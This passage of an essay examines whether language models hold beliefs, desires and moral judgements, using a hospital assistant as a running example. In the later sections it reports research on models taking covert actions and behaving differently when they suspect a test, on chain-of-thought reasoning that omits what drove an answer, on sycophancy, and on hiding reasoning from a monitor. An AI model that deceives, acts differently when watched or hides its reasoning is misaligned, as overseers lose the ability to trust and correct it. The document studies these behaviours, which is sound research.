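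Nine models received 500 cases in each of three settings. In the first, the model judged whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify who among them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, the model predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

Each model answered 16 questions about every case. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rough judgement of likelihood, and the other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For instance, the model might have to:

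- act if the probability is above one third;
- take a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't;
- decide on the basis that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

If the event has probability *p*, the bet is worth taking when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/3. The penalties for errors give the same inequality, so a consistent decision-maker who cares only about expected points should treat all three questions alike.

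Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number *z* and interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no question they fit

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and β must be positive. Suppose α is 1.39 and β is 2. The model is then equally likely to answer yes or no when *z* is 1/3. It answers yes about 80% of the time when *z* is 0.5, and about 20% of the time when *z* is 0.2. A larger β would make it switch more sharply.

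The restriction to such a simple formula matters because, as Wilder points out in the blog post *do llms have beliefs*, one can explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. A belief is a useful explanation only if it has to relate to actions in an orderly way.

In the most capable models, the hidden number ranked unseen answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained roughly 60 to 90% of their variation. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. In the best models, the single question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together, so asking such a model how likely something is provides a good measure of its belief. Weaker models did much worse, and were often more reluctant to act when the same decision was worded as a bet. This effect had largely disappeared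 in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

These beliefs concern whether someone has kidney disease or is the werewolf, and nobody disputes that such questions have true answers. But the fitting uses only the model's own responses, so a hospital could apply it to beliefs about wrongness without deciding which moral claims are true. The assistant could estimate how likely it is that pressing a patient is wrong, recommend whether a nurse should speak to him again, and decide whether to send a reminder, assuming that wrongly pressing someone is twice as bad as wrongly leaving him alone. The hospital would have to leave out the bets, since nobody could settle them.

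Suppose we could predict all these answers from one number. A cognitivist would call it the assistant's confidence that pressing is wrong. A noncognitivist could call it the strength of the assistant's disapproval, which would also vary with its recommendations. In the kidney study, the instructions specify how bad each error is, so it is natural to attribute the remaining variation to belief. In the moral case, the assistant's aversion to wrongdoing may vary too. The method can therefore show that an assistant has a stable moral outlook, but not whether that outlook consists of beliefs or attitudes.

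Asking an agent to state a belief can change the decision it makes next. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) avoids this by asking for beliefs and actions in separate conversations. This is difficult with people, because they remember what they have just said.

### A log of thoughts

Chalmers thinks researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes, and not just the concepts active inside them. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the complete proposition isn't enough either, since a system that represents a war may be predicting it, supposing it for the sake of argument, or trying to bring it about.

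He proposes an ambitious goal that he calls *thought logging*, in which a second system would list the first one's important attitudes as they arise. A log for the hospital assistant might include:

- **Goal:** the patient takes the antibiotic tonight.
- **Judgement (credence 0.9):** he understands what he is refusing.
- **Judgement (credence 0.8):** pressing him is wrong.
- **Goal:** leave him alone.

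Chalmers proposes logging an AI system's attitudes, such as its credences (degrees of belief) and desires. With such a log, staff could see whether an assistant's moral judgement came before its decision, and an extended version would record which attitudes led to which. The log would be in sentences, but the assistant would not need to store any, and Chalmers says his proposal doesn't require a language of thought. It doesn't require a mind either, because he allows for generalised attitudes that even a thermostat can have. He expects the work to take decades.

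One promising tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. A 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet used a list of 34 million entries, with only about 100 nonzero at any time. One entry responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge.

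An entry like this for wrongness would represent a concept rather than a judgement, since the concept is just as active in "pressing him is not wrong". To identify a judgement, researchers would also have to work out what the concept is bound to, and methods for tracing such bindings exist only for simple facts, such as which person lives in which country. Another entry in the 2024 study was active when the model was being sycophantic. As Chalmers observes, someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. So an entry that is active whenever the assistant treats patients kindly may reflect a disposition rather than a thought about kindness. Such an entry could belong to what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent.

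Goals are harder to find than beliefs. To train a probe for belief, researchers use statements they know to be true or false, and assume the model mostly gets them right. They have no comparable list of goals that a model is known to have. They could put a goal in the instructions and see what changes inside the model, but a probe trained this way might detect only that the instructions mention the goal. Williams and colleagues list the difference between believing a proposition and intending to make it true as an important question that research on models' internals has barely investigated.

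### Do language models want anything?

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires as representations of a target state, or as rankings of such states, and concludes that there are good reasons to view many AI systems as having them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's stricter account, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A ranking alone does not meet this standard, because a system could rank outcomes without being disposed to act to achieve the ones it ranks highest.

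In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues set out to measure such rankings. They repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as different numbers of lives saved, and fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. In their statistical model the probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

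Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility fluctuates, and Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability.

Suppose the hospital assistant prefers respecting an informed refusal to meeting the ward's medication target 84% of the time. If the square root is 1, the utilities of these two outcomes must differ by about 1. Suppose it also prefers meeting the target to having tidier notes 84% of the time, so those utilities also differ by about 1. The utilities of respecting the refusal and having tidier notes then differ by about 2, and the assistant should prefer respecting the refusal about 98% of the time. If it is instead evenly split between those two, no set of utilities fits all three results.

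Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller models, and that probes could recover the utilities from the models' activations. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued a life in some countries well above a life in others.

Critics have asked whether these choices express values at all. In the same year, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that language models' answers to questions about cultural values changed with the format of the question. The order of the options can also distort the results. If a model always picks the first outcome, and researchers swap the order and average the results, it will choose each outcome half the time, and the fitted utilities will make it look as if it values both equally. Forcing a choice between two lives also prevents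 the model from answering, as many people would, that they matter equally.

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues more generally that any system that predicts the next word will inevitably have circular preferences when prompted to choose between actions. Suppose the assistant prefers a syrup to a tablet, an injection to the syrup, and the tablet to the injection. A trader could charge it a little for each swap and return it to the option it started with. Circular preferences would rule out perfectly rational desires, but people also have inconsistent preferences, and we don't conclude that they want nothing. How often these cycles occur in decisions that affect patients matters more for a hospital.

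*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports a more damaging experiment, which tests whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. The quality of the models' answers changed when they were encouraged to try harder, told to play a role, or given requests that seemed harmful. It did not change when a better answer would help bring about an outcome the model had reported preferring. The models were not already doing their best, since encouragement improved their answers. By Stalnaker's standard, this is evidence that the reported preferences were not desires.

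Stalnaker's account concerns what someone would do given her beliefs, so another explanation for the result is that the model may not believe a better essay will save anyone's life. To rule this out, researchers would need to check that the model expected its effort to make a difference. The hospital could use a more credible incentive by asking the assistant to write a handover note and telling it, in some trials, that a clear note would stop the night staff from waking a patient who had refused his tablets. If the assistant claims to care about his refusal but its notes are no clearer in those trials, the claim deserves little weight.

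Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that beliefs and desires require both internal representations and robust dispositions to act. They find evidence for the representations and some evidence for the dispositions, notably in games, but judge the overall case inconclusive. That judgment seems right for desires, but the evidence for beliefs is stronger because the work on probes and on choices supports the same conclusion.

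### Training on written principles

A model without settled desires may still act on moral sentences if its developers use those sentences suitably in training. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written *constitution*. In the original 2022 method, a model drafted an answer, criticised it using a principle, such as one against helping people cause harm, and rewrote it. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers, then had a model compare pairs of answers using the principles, and used those comparisons for further training. The much longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 also explains the reasons for its principles.

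In this method, the sentences guide the training, but they may not guide any later decision. A child might learn to say "thank you" from a mother who keeps quoting a rule about manners. Years later, that person may thank people without thinking of the rule, and may even have forgotten it. An assistant trained on "respect informed refusals" could likewise have acquired a habit of backing off when a patient says no, along with a separate ability to quote the principle. The training would then have caused both its explanation and its behaviour, without either causing the other.

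OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a comparable document that describes how its models should behave. *Deliberative alignment*, a technique OpenAI introduced in December 2024, trains a model to recall relevant rules while it reasons. OpenAI first generates examples in which a model is given the rules in its prompt and reasons about how they apply. It then keeps the better examples, deletes the rules from the prompts, and trains the model on what remains, so the model must recall the rules from memory. Further training rewards answers that comply with the rules.

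The model writes the sentences down before it answers, so they can affect each decision. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this kind of training had cut the model o3's rate of covert actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this suspicion itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models' suspicion that they were being tested.

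The simplest way to check whether a principle affects a model's behavior is to vary the principle in training. Suppose a hospital trains two copies of its assistant on the same examples of good conduct, but teaches only one copy the reason behind them, which is that a refusal deserves respect when the patient understands what he is refusing. Both copies then meet a patient who refuses an antibiotic because he thinks it is a sleeping pill. If the copy that was taught the reason corrects his mistake and the other just accepts the refusal, the first copy has learned something from the principle that it did not learn from the examples. This result would not show whether that copy consults the principle when it responds or absorbed its effects during training.

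### Reasoning in words before acting

Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Chalmers warns that this text is often unfaithful to the process that produced it and is likely to leave out important attitudes. It nevertheless seems the easiest way to read a model's attitudes, since it is already in English, or "pre-interpreted", as Chalmers puts it.

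In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An assistant could similarly write a paragraph about a patient's autonomy when it had changed its decision because of a note that the patient's consultant dislikes arguments.

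The experiment shows that a model's written reasoning can omit a cause of its answer, but there is good evidence that the reasoning also has its own effect on the answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case five times without asking for a number. They then gave the model each piece of reasoning and asked several times for a probability. Answers that followed the same reasoning were much more alike than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. The choice of reasoning accounted for around half of the variation.

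Since the model and the case stayed the same, only the written reasoning can explain why the answers clustered in this way. But it may not have influenced the answers by providing reasons. A passage that ends "so this player seems suspicious" could raise the later estimate just by stating a conclusion, whatever evidence came before it.

The result also makes it harder to say whose belief it is. The same model, given the same notes about a patient, could reason differently in two conversations and reach opposite verdicts. Smolin and Wilder find that answers in one conversation still help to predict those in another, so some of the belief belongs to the model and some to the conversation. It is awkward for a moral outlook to be divided this way. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, think that a person exercises a sense of justice over a whole life, and doubt that something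 that lasts only a few minutes could be a person. A patient who deals with the assistant on two consecutive days would at least want it to respect his refusal on both.

Researchers can test whether a moral sentence in a model's reasoning guides its decision by editing the reasoning. The hospital could take a chain of thought that contains the sentence "He understood and refused, so pressing him would be wrong" and have the assistant continue from it 100 times, then delete the sentence and repeat the test. If the assistant leaves the patient alone 92 times with the sentence and 90 times without it, the sentence had little effect on the decision. If the second figure falls to 55, the sentence had a large effect. Freedman and Toni (2026) use a related design in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They have a model choose between two options that differ in several graded attributes,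 then compare its choices with the attribute it names as most important.

A small difference wouldn't show that the assistant had no moral judgement, because the refusal is still in the patient's notes and the model may reach the verdict inside its layers before it writes anything. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind distinguished reasoning a model writes to justify an answer from reasoning it needs to reach one, and found that models have more trouble hiding the second kind from a monitor. "He understood and refused" takes one step, so a capable model probably doesn't need to write it down. Its written reasoning is more likely to matter with a patient who refused on Monday, agreed on Tuesday after his daughter's visit, and now says he can't remember doing either.
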